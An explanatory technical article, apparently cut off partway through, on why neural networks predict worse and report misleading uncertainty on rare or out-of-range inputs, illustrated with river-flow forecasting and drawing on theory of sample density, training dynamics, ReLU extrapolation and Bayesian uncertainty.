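# Why neural networks err, and misjudge their own error, on rare and extreme inputs

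## What it means for an input to be rare, and what a model can say about it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training sets those weights so that the function's outputs match known examples. Most examples in a natural dataset are ordinary, so a network usually predicts well on common kinds of input and worse on rare or extreme ones, such as the weather that precedes a record flood. Many systems also estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. On rare inputs, that estimate may rise with the error, stay flat or even fall.

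### Predicting river flow from weather

Regression means predicting a number rather than a category. One example is forecasting a river's flow from the weather upstream, which Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained networks to do for 269 catchments in western Canada. They used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence step by step and carry information forward from earlier steps. For each day, the network takes in a year of daily precipitation and daily maximum and minimum temperature, along with five fixed facts about the catchment, such as its area and slope. It predicts the day's flow in millimetres, which is the volume of water that leaves the catchment divided by the catchment's area. The training data covered about 2.28 million catchment-days from 1980 to 2005, and the test data about 878,000 from 2013 to 2022.

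Training works by lowering a loss, a single score of how far the outputs lie from the recorded values. The usual loss in regression is the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is the recorded flow in example i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and N is the number of examples. Gallant and Wilson used a variant that first divides each error by the normal variability of that catchment's flow, so that the most variable rivers do not dominate.

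Each example counts once in the sum of squared errors, so common kinds of day supply most of the terms. But squaring gives large errors more weight, so a 10 mm error adds a hundred times as much to the sum as a 1 mm error. The error curves in Gallant and Wilson's appendix imply that the worst-predicted tenth of the test days made up about 98 percent of the total squared error, so the average error in a problem like this mostly reflects a small minority of days.

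Training density is the number of training examples near a given input. One common way to measure it, kernel density estimation, places a small bump on each training example and adds them up. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) plots prediction errors against this kind of density estimate, and the errors grow as the density falls. The model was a formula found by evolutionary search, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

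### What a shortage of examples costs

The effect is easiest to see in a simple average. Suppose a hydrologist estimates the average flow for one kind of day by averaging the N recorded flows for such days. If the records scatter around the true average with a standard deviation σ, the typical error of the estimate, called its standard error, is σ/√N. This is 0.05σ with 400 records and 0.5σ with 4, so having a hundredth of the data makes the typical error ten times as large.

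*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) uses the same formula to build confidence intervals. At the 95 percent level, the interval extends about 0.1 noise units either side of the average for 400 records, and about 1 noise unit for 4. The formula assumes that the records are independent, but river records often are not. Four days of one flood carry less information than four separate floods.

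A network fits one function to all the data instead of averaging within bins, so its prediction for a rare day also draws on days that resemble it. This helps if the river responds similarly to both kinds of day and misleads if it doesn't.

### Three cases of rarity

An input can be rare and still lie inside the training range, the part of the input space that the training examples cover. Heavy rain on deep snow during a warm spell might be an example. The records contain many days with each of these conditions, but perhaps only a handful with all three. Such a day falls in a sparse region, which contains a few training examples and has more on several sides of it.

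An input beyond the training range, such as a heat wave hotter than any in the records, requires extrapolation. Whether a model can predict correctly there depends on the law behind the data and on whether the model has captured it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, states that very far from the training set a model "will never make correct predictions", but that is too strong as a general rule. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a test problem with a repeating pattern, in which a formula fitted to less than one full period gave almost exact answers on many distant inputs, because the pattern there repeated the part it had been fitted to. An ensemble of six networks failed on the same inputs.

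The edge of the training range is also hard to define. A standard definition uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every training example, and counts anything outside it as extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that with more than about 100 input numbers, a new point almost never falls inside the hull. The river network takes in 1,100 numbers per prediction (three weather variables for 365 days, plus the five fixed facts), so by this definition nearly every test day would be an extrapolation, including days with only drizzle.

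In reply, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, examined the last hidden layer, the network's final internal representation of an input before the output. Most test points lay inside the convex hull of the training data there, and closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that a model may do better on a point just outside the hull but near known examples than on a point inside it where examples are sparse. It therefore seems best to define the training range by closeness to training examples, without a sharp boundary.

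Researchers confuse these cases in practice. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 700 tests that looked like extrapolation. Some removed every compound of one chemical element from the training data and then measured how well a model predicted the energies of those compounds. In 85 percent of these leave-one-element-out tests on one large database, a network that represents crystals as graphs explained over 95 percent of the variance. Most of the held-out materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. The poor results, notably for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, came mainly from materials outside the training domain, and on those tests more training data helped little or even made predictions worse.

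Finally, the target value can be rare while the inputs look ordinary. Jiang, Tarasova and colleagues (2024), in *Compounding effects in flood drivers challenge estimates of extreme river floods*, examined 124,642 yearly peak flows in 3,527 catchments and used a machine learning model to attribute each peak to recent rain, temperature, soil moisture or snowpack. About 52 percent of all peaks had at least two main drivers, compared with 71 percent of floods that occur on a river once in ten years or less often. The rain or snowpack behind these multi-driver floods was often unremarkable by itself. The shares depend on the threshold for a "main" driver, but the pattern held under the other thresholds that Jiang and colleagues tried.

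Rare inputs also often have ordinary results. *Examining why trends in very heavy precipitation should not be mistaken* (2015) reports that across 390 US watersheds, rainfall at the 99th percentile produced flow at the 99th percentile only 36 percent of the time. Dry ground soaks up much of the water, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) gives this as part of the reason a 1,000-year storm need not cause a 1,000-year flood.

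Whether a given flood day counts as a rare input depends partly on which variables the model receives. If soil moisture is among them, moderate rain on saturated soil may be an unusual combination, which makes the day a rare input. If it is not, that day's rainfall gives no sign of danger. Gallant and Wilson's network has no soil moisture input and has to infer wetness from the past year's weather. On 603 of their test days, the flow exceeded the highest value in the catchment's training record. Those days have extreme target values, but their inputs probably range from ordinary to rare.

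This uneven spread of target values is called imbalanced regression. *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates* (2026) distinguishes two ways to address it: reweighting existing examples and changing which examples researchers collect. Either approach may miss a rare input whose target value is common.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome that more data of the same kind would not remove. For squared error the two add up neatly. If f is the true average flow for some input and σ² is the variance of actual flows around it, the expected squared error of a prediction ŷ is

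σ² + (ŷ − f)²

The first term is aleatoric. The second is the penalty for not knowing f. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) calls this penalty the excess risk and links it to epistemic uncertainty.

In the averaging example, the expected squared error for a new day is 1.0025 noise units squared with 400 records and 1.25 with 4. Taking square roots, the typical forecast error rises by about 12 percent, although the typical error in the estimated average is ten times larger. Having few records does little harm in this case, so very large errors on rare inputs need a further cause, such as a function that is systematically wrong in that region.

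Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model's inputs. If rainfall is the only input, whether a 99th-percentile storm brings a 99th-percentile flow appears random. Overall, 36 percent of these storms do, but splitting them by soil moisture gives 62 percent in wet periods and 13 percent in dry ones. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the broader point that extra measurements can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, although it is often called irreducible. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way split itself contains contradictions. The split is still useful for judging whether more examples of the same kind would help.

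### Reported uncertainty, calibration and coverage

An ordinary regression network outputs one number with no estimate of its uncertainty. Engineers can add a second output for the expected spread of outcomes, or they can train an ensemble of several models with some random variation and use their disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Gallant and Wilson trained ten copies of their network on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Other methods, such as Gaussian processes, derive a spread from an explicit assumption about how the unknown function varies between inputs.

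Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the intervals a model reports. If 95 percent intervals contain the truth only 80 percent of the time, the model is overconfident. Calibration is broader and means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives a 10 percent chance of flooding on each of many days, floods occur on about one in ten of them.

A model's intervals can have good coverage overall but very bad coverage on rare inputs. Suppose 1 percent of days are rare, and a model's 90 percent intervals contain the true value on 10 percent of those days and on 90.8 percent of the others. Overall coverage is still 90 percent. Conformal intervals, which take their width from errors on held-out data, guarantee only overall coverage. In a toy problem, Haußmann and colleagues compared four methods of reporting uncertainty. All four came close to their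 stated coverage inside the training range but deviated clearly from it when the test included points outside that range.

### Right or wrong, confident or not

Suppose the true flow on some rare day is 30 mm. A forecast with an interval can turn out in four ways (the numbers are invented):

| | Narrow interval | Wide interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast close to the truth | 29 ± 2: right and confident | 29 ± 15: right but needlessly uncertain |
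| Forecast far from the truth | 18 ± 2: wrong and confident | 18 ± 15: wrong and uncertain |

*An Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Defect Detection in Casting Products* (2021) sorts a classifier's predictions in the same way and treats confident errors as the worst outcome. A needless warning also does harm, because people stop heeding warnings. It is harder to identify from a single day, because a forecaster whose errors are typically 15 mm will sometimes be within 1 mm by luck. Only a long run of close forecasts shows that the intervals were too wide.

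A model's error and the uncertainty it reports have separate causes. Gallant and Wilson write the error of each ensemble member as b + δ, where b is an error shared by all members and δ is the member's own random deviation. Disagreement between members depends only on δ, because subtracting one member's prediction from another's cancels b. If ten networks all predicted between 17 and 19 mm on the 30 mm day, they would agree to within 2 mm, but each would be at least 11 mm too low.

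Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trace shared error to limited data and to regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its examples too closely. They note that disagreement among the members of a standard ensemble also leaves out how much the predictions would change with a different sample of examples, because all the members learn from the same dataset. They advise treating estimates based on this disagreement as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty.

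On the rivers, the scatter of the actual errors was about twice the ensemble's spread at ordinary flows and about 18 times the spread on the 603 days with flows above the training record. Some gap is normal because the errors include aleatoric scatter and mistakes in the flow measurements, which the spread doesn't represent, so the growth of the gap is more informative than its size. The spread still tended to be larger where the errors were larger, so it kept much of its value for ranking forecasts, even though it badly understated how large the errors could be.

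### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers can prove how a network must behave under stated assumptions, but practical networks may not meet those assumptions. Researchers can also isolate the effect of missing extremes in controlled experiments, by withholding extreme examples from training and keeping everything else fixed. However, the withheld examples have all been observed or simulated, and a future flood may differ from them.

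Records from working systems show how models perform on inputs that occur naturally, but they contain few extreme cases, and the recorded values are themselves uncertain. For example, hydrologists infer high flows from the water level with a curve that they often have to extend past its measured range, and Gallant and Wilson cite typical errors of 10 to 20 percent for high flows. Trials of remedies compare models with and without some change, and can measure both the improvement on rare inputs and any harm to performance on common ones. A remedy can work even if its designers were wrong about why the original model failed.

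## Theory: why predictions are worse where examples are few or absent

### The arithmetic of an average

Training lowers the average loss, and rare examples have little weight in an average. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, and a model is wrong by 1 unit on 990 ordinary ones and by 3 units on 10 extreme ones. The mean squared error is (990 × 1 + 10 × 9) / 1,000 = 1.08. Predicting the extreme examples perfectly would lower it by 0.09. Cutting the squared error on the ordinary examples by 10 percent, which only reduces each error from 1 unit to about 0.95, would lower it more, by 0.099.

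Squaring gives larger errors disproportionate weight. If the errors on the ten extremes were about 10 units each, they would contribute as much to the loss as all the other examples together, and correcting them would lower it efficiently. Averaging the loss over examples can therefore explain why training leaves moderate errors on rare examples, but not why it would leave very large ones. In the river study, a tenth of the test days supplied nearly all the squared error, but errors that appear only on test days are not part of the loss that training reduces.

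The argument also depends on the model being unable to fit everything. Large networks can often match every training example, including the extremes, and then the weights in the average no longer affect the fit at those examples. Predictions are worse on rare inputs only if examples, training time or the flexibility of the fitted function is limited.

### The accuracy that a given density allows

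With fewer examples, accuracy suffers however long the training lasts. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov (2022), in *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator*, worked out by how much for a simple class of problems. There is one input x between 0 and 1, and the true function f₀ has a slope below 1 everywhere. Each of the n recorded values equals f₀(x) plus noise with a variance of 1. Among all functions with slopes of at most 1, they choose the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. If p(x) is the density of training examples at x, the expected squared error per example for any fixed candidate f is

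1 + ∫ (f₀(x) − f(x))² p(x) dx

The 1 comes from noise, and no choice of f can remove it. The integral weights the error at each x by p(x), as in the example with 1,000 data points.

They then prove that the error of the fitted function at each x is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(log n / (n·p(x)))^(1/3)

A window average shows where the power of one third comes from. One could estimate f₀ at x by averaging all the records within a distance t of x. The true function can change by up to t over that distance, which adds an error of up to t. The window holds about 2t·n·p(x) records, so noise adds an error of about 1/√(2t·n·p(x)). Widening the window reduces the error from noise but allows more error from changes in the function. The two balance when t³ is proportional to 1/(n·p(x)), so the error bound scales as the cube root of 1/(n·p(x)). The logarithm appears because the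 guarantee covers every x at once.

The product n·p(x) acts as a local sample size. Where the density is a hundredth as high, the error is about 4.6 times as large, the cube root of 100. This is smaller than the tenfold increase in the error of the hydrologist's simple average, because the window can widen to include examples farther away. Widening the window works only if the function changes slowly.

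Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov also prove that no method can achieve a better rate across this whole class of functions. Least squares minimises an average that gives sparse regions little weight, but in this setting it does as well in those regions as any method could, apart from constant factors. The remaining error therefore comes from missing information rather than from the choice of loss.

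How much this matters depends on where people use the model. One of their examples is a model fit at one hospital and applied at another, where the patients differ in age or income. Its average error stays low if the second hospital has few patients of the kinds that were rare at the first, but can become large if it has many.

These proofs concern one input and an exact minimiser over a simple class of functions. Training fits a neural network step by step, and engineers usually stop it before it reaches a minimum.

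### Why sparse regions take longer to learn

Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, studied how the density of examples affects the speed of training. Their main result is that a network learns a pattern of frequency k at a point x in a time of order

k^d / p(x)

Frequency is the number of times the pattern rises and falls across the input space. The inputs lie on a sphere and have d coordinates, so d is 2 for a circle and 3 for an ordinary sphere. Fine patterns take longer to learn than coarse ones, and halving the density of training examples doubles the time.

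The argument uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much training on one input changes the output at another. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A step that corrects the output at x′ also shifts the output at x, in proportion to

K(x, x′) = E[ ⟨∂f(x)/∂w, ∂f(x′)/∂w⟩ ]

Here f is the network's output and w stands for its weights. Each ∂f/∂w is a list of how strongly the output responds to each weight, and the angle brackets multiply two such lists entry by entry and add up the results. E is the average over random starting weights. The kernel is large when the outputs at both inputs depend on the same weights in the same way. In an extremely wide network each weight barely moves during training, so K stays almost constant and the course of training can be calculated:

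1. Put the errors on the n training examples in a list r. One step of size η turns r into approximately (I − ηH)r, where I is the identity matrix and H is the n × n table of kernel values between pairs of examples.
2. Certain patterns of error, the eigenvectors of H, keep their shape and only shrink. A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step, so it takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps to fade.
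3. With many examples, sums over examples become integrals in which dense regions count for more. The patterns φ then satisfy ∫ K(x, z) p(z) φ(z) dz = λφ(x).
4. On a circle where the density is constant within each stretch, this equation reduces to φ″ = −c(p/λ)φ, with c a constant. Its solutions are waves, and within each stretch their frequency k satisfies k² = cp/λ.
5. Rearranging gives λ = cp/k². Since the training time is proportional to 1/λ, it is proportional to k²/p.

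Basri and colleagues proved a version of this for the circle: they showed that the lowest density anywhere on the circle limits the time needed to fit a wave everywhere. For higher dimensions, k^d/p is a conjecture based on experiments. They trained a two-layer network on a circle with three regions whose densities were in the ratio 1:2:4. From densest to sparsest, the fitting times were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89, close to the prediction. On an ordinary sphere, with one half two, three or four times as dense as the other, the sparse half took 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as long. This effect was weaker than predicted, which they attributed to sensitivity to how the points were sampled.

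The formula also implies that, for inputs on a circle, a network takes as long to learn a slow trend in a sparse region as it takes to learn a pattern with ten times the frequency in a region with 100 times the data density.

This creates a problem for early stopping, the common practice of ending training when the error on held-out data stops falling, which aims to stop before the network fits the noise. If the true function varies slowly and the noise varies quickly, no single stopping time suits both the sparse and dense regions. By the time the network has learned the slow trend in the sparse region, it has also learned much of the noise in the dense one. In a demonstration by Basri and colleagues, the network needed 40 passes through the data to fit the slow part of the target in the sparse half, and by then it had fitted most of the fine detail in the dense half.

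Suppose, using invented numbers, that the error in the trend falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 100 steps in the dense region. In a sparse region with a quarter of the density, the same fall takes 400 steps. After 300 steps, 5 percent of the initial error remains in the dense region and 47 percent in the sparse one. Held-out data usually have the same uneven distribution as the training data, so a stopping time chosen with them will tend to suit the dense region. Networks also often start with outputs near zero, which is the average target after the usual rescaling of targets. An unfinished fit will then tend to be too close to the average, and so too low for a flood.

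### Limits of the kernel model

The kernel calculation describes an idealised network. Basri and colleagues extend part of it to deep networks of finite width, but their proof requires a width that grows at least as fast as the 24th power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that is 10⁷² units per layer, ignoring the other factors in the bound. The prediction may still hold for real networks at far smaller widths, as it did for the two-layer network on the circle.

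A more serious limit is that many networks do not train this way. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) contrasts two regimes. With large starting weights, the weights stay close to their initial values and the kernel model applies. With small starting weights, they change a great deal, training becomes strongly nonlinear, and the network adapts to features of the data. The density result has not been proved for networks with small starting weights.

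The training method also affects how quickly a model learns rare classes. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) examines a simple classifier on random data with a few common classes and many rare ones. Gradient descent made slow progress on the rare classes, while Adam, a popular method that rescales the step for each weight, was less affected. Imbalance alone was not enough to cause the delay, since gradient descent fitted every class quickly when the examples were almost orthogonal, meaning they had almost nothing in common.

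That exception fits the kernel argument. Examples in a dense region are learned faster because a correction at one also helps its neighbours. If the kernel between different examples is close to zero, a correction at one barely affects the others, so having many neighbours does not speed up learning. The experiment involved classification, so it is only indirect evidence about regression.

*Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (Yu, Yang and Townsend, 2022) keeps the kernel model but drops the assumption that density is constant within regions. It shows that weighting each example by 1/(n·p(x)), where n is the number of examples and p(x) is the data density at x, approximately restores the learning speeds of evenly spread data. Reweighting is therefore a plausible remedy for slow training, but it adds no information about the sparse region.

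### Where a ReLU network bends

A network also has limited flexibility. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs the larger of zero and its input. With one input and one hidden layer, the fitted function is a chain of straight segments, and each hidden unit adds at most one bend.

A straight segment cannot follow a curve exactly. The straight line joining the points on the curve x² at x = a and x = b lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x) between them. The gap is widest in the middle, where it equals h²/4 for a segment of width h. A segment 1 unit wide is wrong by up to 0.25, and one 3 units wide by up to 2.25. Shifting the line down by half the largest gap halves the worst error, and no straight line does better. Accuracy therefore depends on having short segments where the function curves.

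*Exactness at Inference* reports an experiment that separates the number of bends from their position. Networks with 12 hidden units learned x² between −3 and 3 from 5, 10, 25 or 150 evenly spaced points. From 5 to 150 points, the number of usable bends, where the slope changed by more than 0.05, rose from 10 to 12, while the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Almost all the improvement came from better placement, since the network had most of its bends even with 5 points, but there was too little data to position them well.

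The points in that experiment were evenly spaced, so it does not directly show what happens when one region has fewer examples than another. A short calculation suggests that errors would be larger in the sparser region. Suppose a network has a fixed number of bends and places them to minimize the average squared error. On a segment of width h, the squared error is proportional to (f″)²h⁴, where f″ is the curvature, and the average weights it by the density of examples, p. The best segment width is then proportional to (p·(f″)²)^(−1/5). If the curvature is the same everywhere, a region with a hundredth of the density gets segments about 2.5 times as wide, and its errors are about 6.3 times as large. This would happen even with perfect training and no noise, only because the number of bends is limited and the loss is an average.

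In a related test, *Exactness at Inference* found that the worst errors of 24 trained networks were 1.3 to 14.9 times as large as those of the best possible chain with the same number of segments.

The number of pieces needed also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Keeping the error below ε on a function that curves in all d directions takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces. For ε = 0.01, that is 10 pieces with one input and 100,000 with five. Networks with hundreds of inputs can work only because the functions they learn are much simpler than this worst case.

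Very wide networks have more bends than they need, so a shortage of bends cannot explain their errors. Many functions fit the training examples, and the predictions between examples depend on which one training selects. Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, analysed the networks with one hidden layer that have the smallest weights among all those that pass through every training point. If the data curve in opposite directions on either side of a gap, the network crosses the gap in a straight line. If they curve in the same direction, the network may also curve that way, within limits set by the neighbouring points.

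It follows that if the data have no noise and the true function's slope never exceeds L, the error at any input is at most 2L times the distance to the nearest training example. This bound grows in proportion to the width of the gap between examples, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Hanin considers it plausible that gradient descent with a slight penalty on large weights finds such functions, but leaves the question open.

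### Straight lines beyond the last example

An input beyond the training range has no examples on its far side to constrain the function. In the kernel description of training, training changes the prediction at a new input only through that input's similarity to the training examples. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses a related kernel to study a network trained on images of the digits 0 to 4. Training separated those five digits clearly but left the unseen digits 5 to 9 mixed together. Predictions were poor even for new inputs close to the training data and became worse further away.

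For ReLU networks the outcome is more specific. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network in the kernel regime becomes linear along any straight path leading away from the origin. Let v be a direction and t the distance travelled. As t grows,

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β·h

for any further step h. The slope β depends on the direction and on the training data, and the difference between the actual slope and β shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that standard ReLU networks of any fixed depth eventually become linear, without the kernel assumption, but their theorem gives no distance at which this happens.

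In practice, a network's predictions become nearly linear just outside the training range. Xu and colleagues tested more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and training settings. For each one, they fitted straight lines to the network's predictions just outside that range, along thousands of random directions. The line always explained more than 99 percent of the variation. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, all of which curve.

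Suppose a network has learned x² up to x = 4 and continues along the tangent there, which has a slope of 8. Its prediction is 16 + 8(x − 4), and the shortfall is (x − 4)²:

| x | True value | Prediction | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 24 | 4% |
| 8 | 64 | 48 | 25% |
| 16 | 256 | 112 | 56% |

Just past the edge the error is small, and someone testing only there might conclude that the model extrapolates well.

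The theorem of Xu and colleagues does not establish that β equals the slope at the edge of the training data. The networks that Hanin analysed continue the line through the last two training points. With points at 3.9 and 4, the slope is 7.9 and the prediction at x = 8 is 47.6, close to the tangent. But if a network passes exactly through noisy points, their noise also affects its predictions beyond the data. If each of those two values has a typical error of 0.1, this noise alone produces a typical error of about 5.7 at x = 8.

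How a model extrapolates depends on the direction of an input from the training data as well as its distance. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds that the kernel model extrapolates quadratically, rather than linearly, to points close to the origin. Shifting all the inputs by a constant can therefore change how the model extrapolates.

### Other activation functions

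A network's predictions far from its training data depend largely on its activation, the function that each unit applies to its input. The activation tanh levels off at −1 and 1, and Ziyin and colleagues proved that the output of a tanh network approaches a constant as the input moves farther in any direction. If such a network levelled off exactly at the edge of the training data in the example above, it would predict 16 at x = 8, which is 48 too low and three times the tangent's error.

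However, predictions need not level off right at the edge of the training range. *Exactness at Inference* describes a network trained on x² between −3 and 3, with sigmoid units, whose outputs also level off. x² is at most 9 in that range, but the predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The recurrent networks in the river study also contain bounded units, which limit how high their output can go.

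A whole network can extrapolate differently from its individual units. The activation GELU, common in transformers (the architecture behind most language models), flattens out on one side and grows linearly on the other. But a GELU network fitted to x² usually contains some units that grow to the left and others that grow to the right, so the network grows on both sides. One such network, again trained between −3 and 3, ended with slopes of 5.50 and −5.93, near the true slopes of 6 and −6 at the edges of that range. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

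These results apply to networks whose output can grow without limit. In some networks with many inputs or with normalisation layers, the output instead drifts towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs.

### When extrapolation succeeds

Continuing in a straight line is correct if the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network in the kernel regime can learn a linear function of d inputs exactly, everywhere, from only 2d examples placed along d perpendicular directions and their opposites. With randomly drawn examples, the network approaches the true function as the number of examples grows, provided that they cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were small when the training data covered every direction, and much larger when one input was always the same or when some inputs took only positive or only negative values.

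So a network needs varied data even to learn a linear law. If heavy rain and deep snow never occur together in the records, the training data don't cover some directions in the input space, and the guarantee no longer holds for a day with both.

A network can also extrapolate a function with corners, but only if it can represent the function and the training data reveal every part of it. *Exactness at Inference* reports that a ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval that includes the corner at zero extrapolates with almost no error. But a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth will not reproduce the other 47, although a ReLU network could represent them all.

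Training data often do not show which function will hold outside their range. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare x² with 4^(x−1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they stay close in between, but at x = 10, x² is 100 and 4^(x−1) is 262,144. A network trained on noisy values of x² between 1 and 2 had an average error of 1.2 percent of the typical value within that range and 85.1 percent between 2 and 10. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of both x and y had an error of 3.2 percent between 2 and 10, because x² is a straight line in those coordinates. Taking the logarithm of y alone, which suits 4^(x−1), gave errors above 9,999 percent.

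More data inside the range may not settle which law is right. Suppose two candidate laws typically differ there by ε, the noise has standard deviation σ, and there are n examples. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee picking the right law with a probability above

Φ(√n·ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a hundredth of σ, 400 examples allow at most a 54 percent chance of being right, barely better than tossing a coin. Even 40,000 examples allow only 84 percent. A few examples just beyond the old range can do far more, because the laws separate there. If they differ by one noise unit at the new points, 4 points give an 84 percent chance and 16 give 98 percent.

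A better choice of inputs can also remove the need to extrapolate. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on one full cycle of sin(x), and its error over the next cycle was 155.9 percent. An identical network that received sin(x) and cos(x) as its inputs had an error of 0.3 percent, because the inputs for every later x matched values from its training. Choosing those inputs required knowing in advance that the pattern repeats and how often, and hydrologists rarely know the law governing the weather behind a record flood that well.

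### Underprediction that more examples would not cure

Models also underpredict observed extremes for a reason unrelated to the scarcity of examples. The expected squared error for a given input is lowest when the prediction equals the average outcome for that input, so an ideal model trained with squared loss predicts this average, called the conditional mean. The highest outcomes for that input are above the average, so the model underpredicts them.

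The size of the effect is easy to calculate when forecasts and outcomes are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve. Measure outcomes y in standard deviations from their average, and let R², the share of the variance that the forecasts explain, be 0.64. Then y = ŷ + e, where the ideal forecast ŷ has a variance of 0.64 and the unpredictable part e has a variance of 0.36. Among all cases with a given outcome, the average forecast is

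E[ŷ | y] = R²·y

For outcomes 4 standard deviations above average, the forecasts average 0.64 × 4 = 2.56. The remaining 1.44 comes from e, which cannot be predicted from the inputs. Even infinitely many examples would not change these numbers. Better inputs would raise the average forecast, to 3.6 if R² were 0.9.

Among all the cases in which this ideal model forecasts 2.56, the outcomes average 2.56, so the model is unbiased in the ordinary sense. But its forecasts vary less than the outcomes do. Outcomes of 4 or more occur about once in 32,000 cases, while forecasts of 4 or more occur about once in 3.5 million.

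Selecting days because the observed flow was extreme also selects days on which the unpredictable part happened to be high, so even a perfect model will appear to underpredict on them. The 603 river days with flows above the training record were selected this way, and some of the underprediction there probably comes from this. River flow is far from Gaussian, so the factor of 0.64 would not apply even if R² were the same. Grouping days by their inputs or by the forecast avoids the problem. For example, if outcomes average 4 on days when the model forecasts 2.56, the model really does underpredict on those days.

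Raising the forecasts to match the observed extremes would make them too high on average for the same inputs. It is better to report the spread of outcomes as well, because a single number doesn't show how likely an extreme is. When the ideal model forecasts 2.56, outcomes scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the chance of 4 or more is about 0.8 percent, roughly 260 times the usual chance.

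## Theory: when reported confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs and when it does not

In the last example, the spread of outcomes around each forecast was given. A real model has to estimate that spread, and on rare inputs it should also allow for errors in its own fitted function. The law of total variance adds the two together. For an outcome y at a new input x, with training data D and uncertain weights w,

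Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, w)] + Var(E[y | x, w])

The outer average and variance run over all the weights that remain plausible after training. The first term is the aleatoric part. The second is the epistemic part, which measures how much the predicted average differs between plausible sets of weights. Whether the epistemic part grows on an unfamiliar input depends on where the training examples lie and which functions the model allows.

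### A line with an uncertain slope

Bayesian linear regression is the simplest case. Suppose y = wx plus noise with a variance of 1. Before any data arrive, the slope w has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, called the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the recorded data, and the result, called the posterior, describes which slopes remain plausible. Its logarithm is, up to a constant,

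−w²/2 − Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)²/2 = −½(1 + Σxᵢ²)w² + (Σxᵢyᵢ)w + constant

The w² term in the log density of a Gaussian with variance v is −w²/(2v), so the slope has variance 1/(1 + Σxᵢ²). This is 0.01 if the squared inputs sum to 99. The predicted average at x is wx, so its variance is then 0.01x², and its standard deviation grows from 0.1 at x = 1 to 1 at x = 10.

With several inputs, direction matters as well as distance. Suppose the inputs are rain and snow depth, the squared rain values sum to 99, and no training day had any snow. The rain coefficient then has a variance of 0.01, while the snow coefficient keeps its prior variance of 1. A day with one unit of each has an epistemic variance of 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, about a hundred times that of a day with the same rain and no snow.

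The targets yᵢ appear only in the term that is linear in w. They change the estimated slope but not its variance, so a poor fit to the data cannot make this model less confident. The model also cannot account for functions it excludes. Suppose the 99 training inputs are all either 1 or −1, and the true function is x³. At those inputs x³ equals x, so a line fits well, with an estimated slope of about 0.99. At x = 10 the model predicts 9.9, but the true value is 1,000. The reported standard deviation there, including noise, is 1.4, which is higher than at the training inputs but far too small for an error of this size.

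### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process puts the prior on the function itself instead of on a slope. It assumes that the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Unlike the neural tangent kernel, which describes training, this kernel is an assumption about the unknown function. After training, the variance of the function at a new input x* is

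k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k*

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction from the data. K is the table of kernel values between training inputs, k* lists the kernel values between x* and each training input, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The targets do not appear here either, so with a fixed kernel the variance depends only on where the inputs lie.

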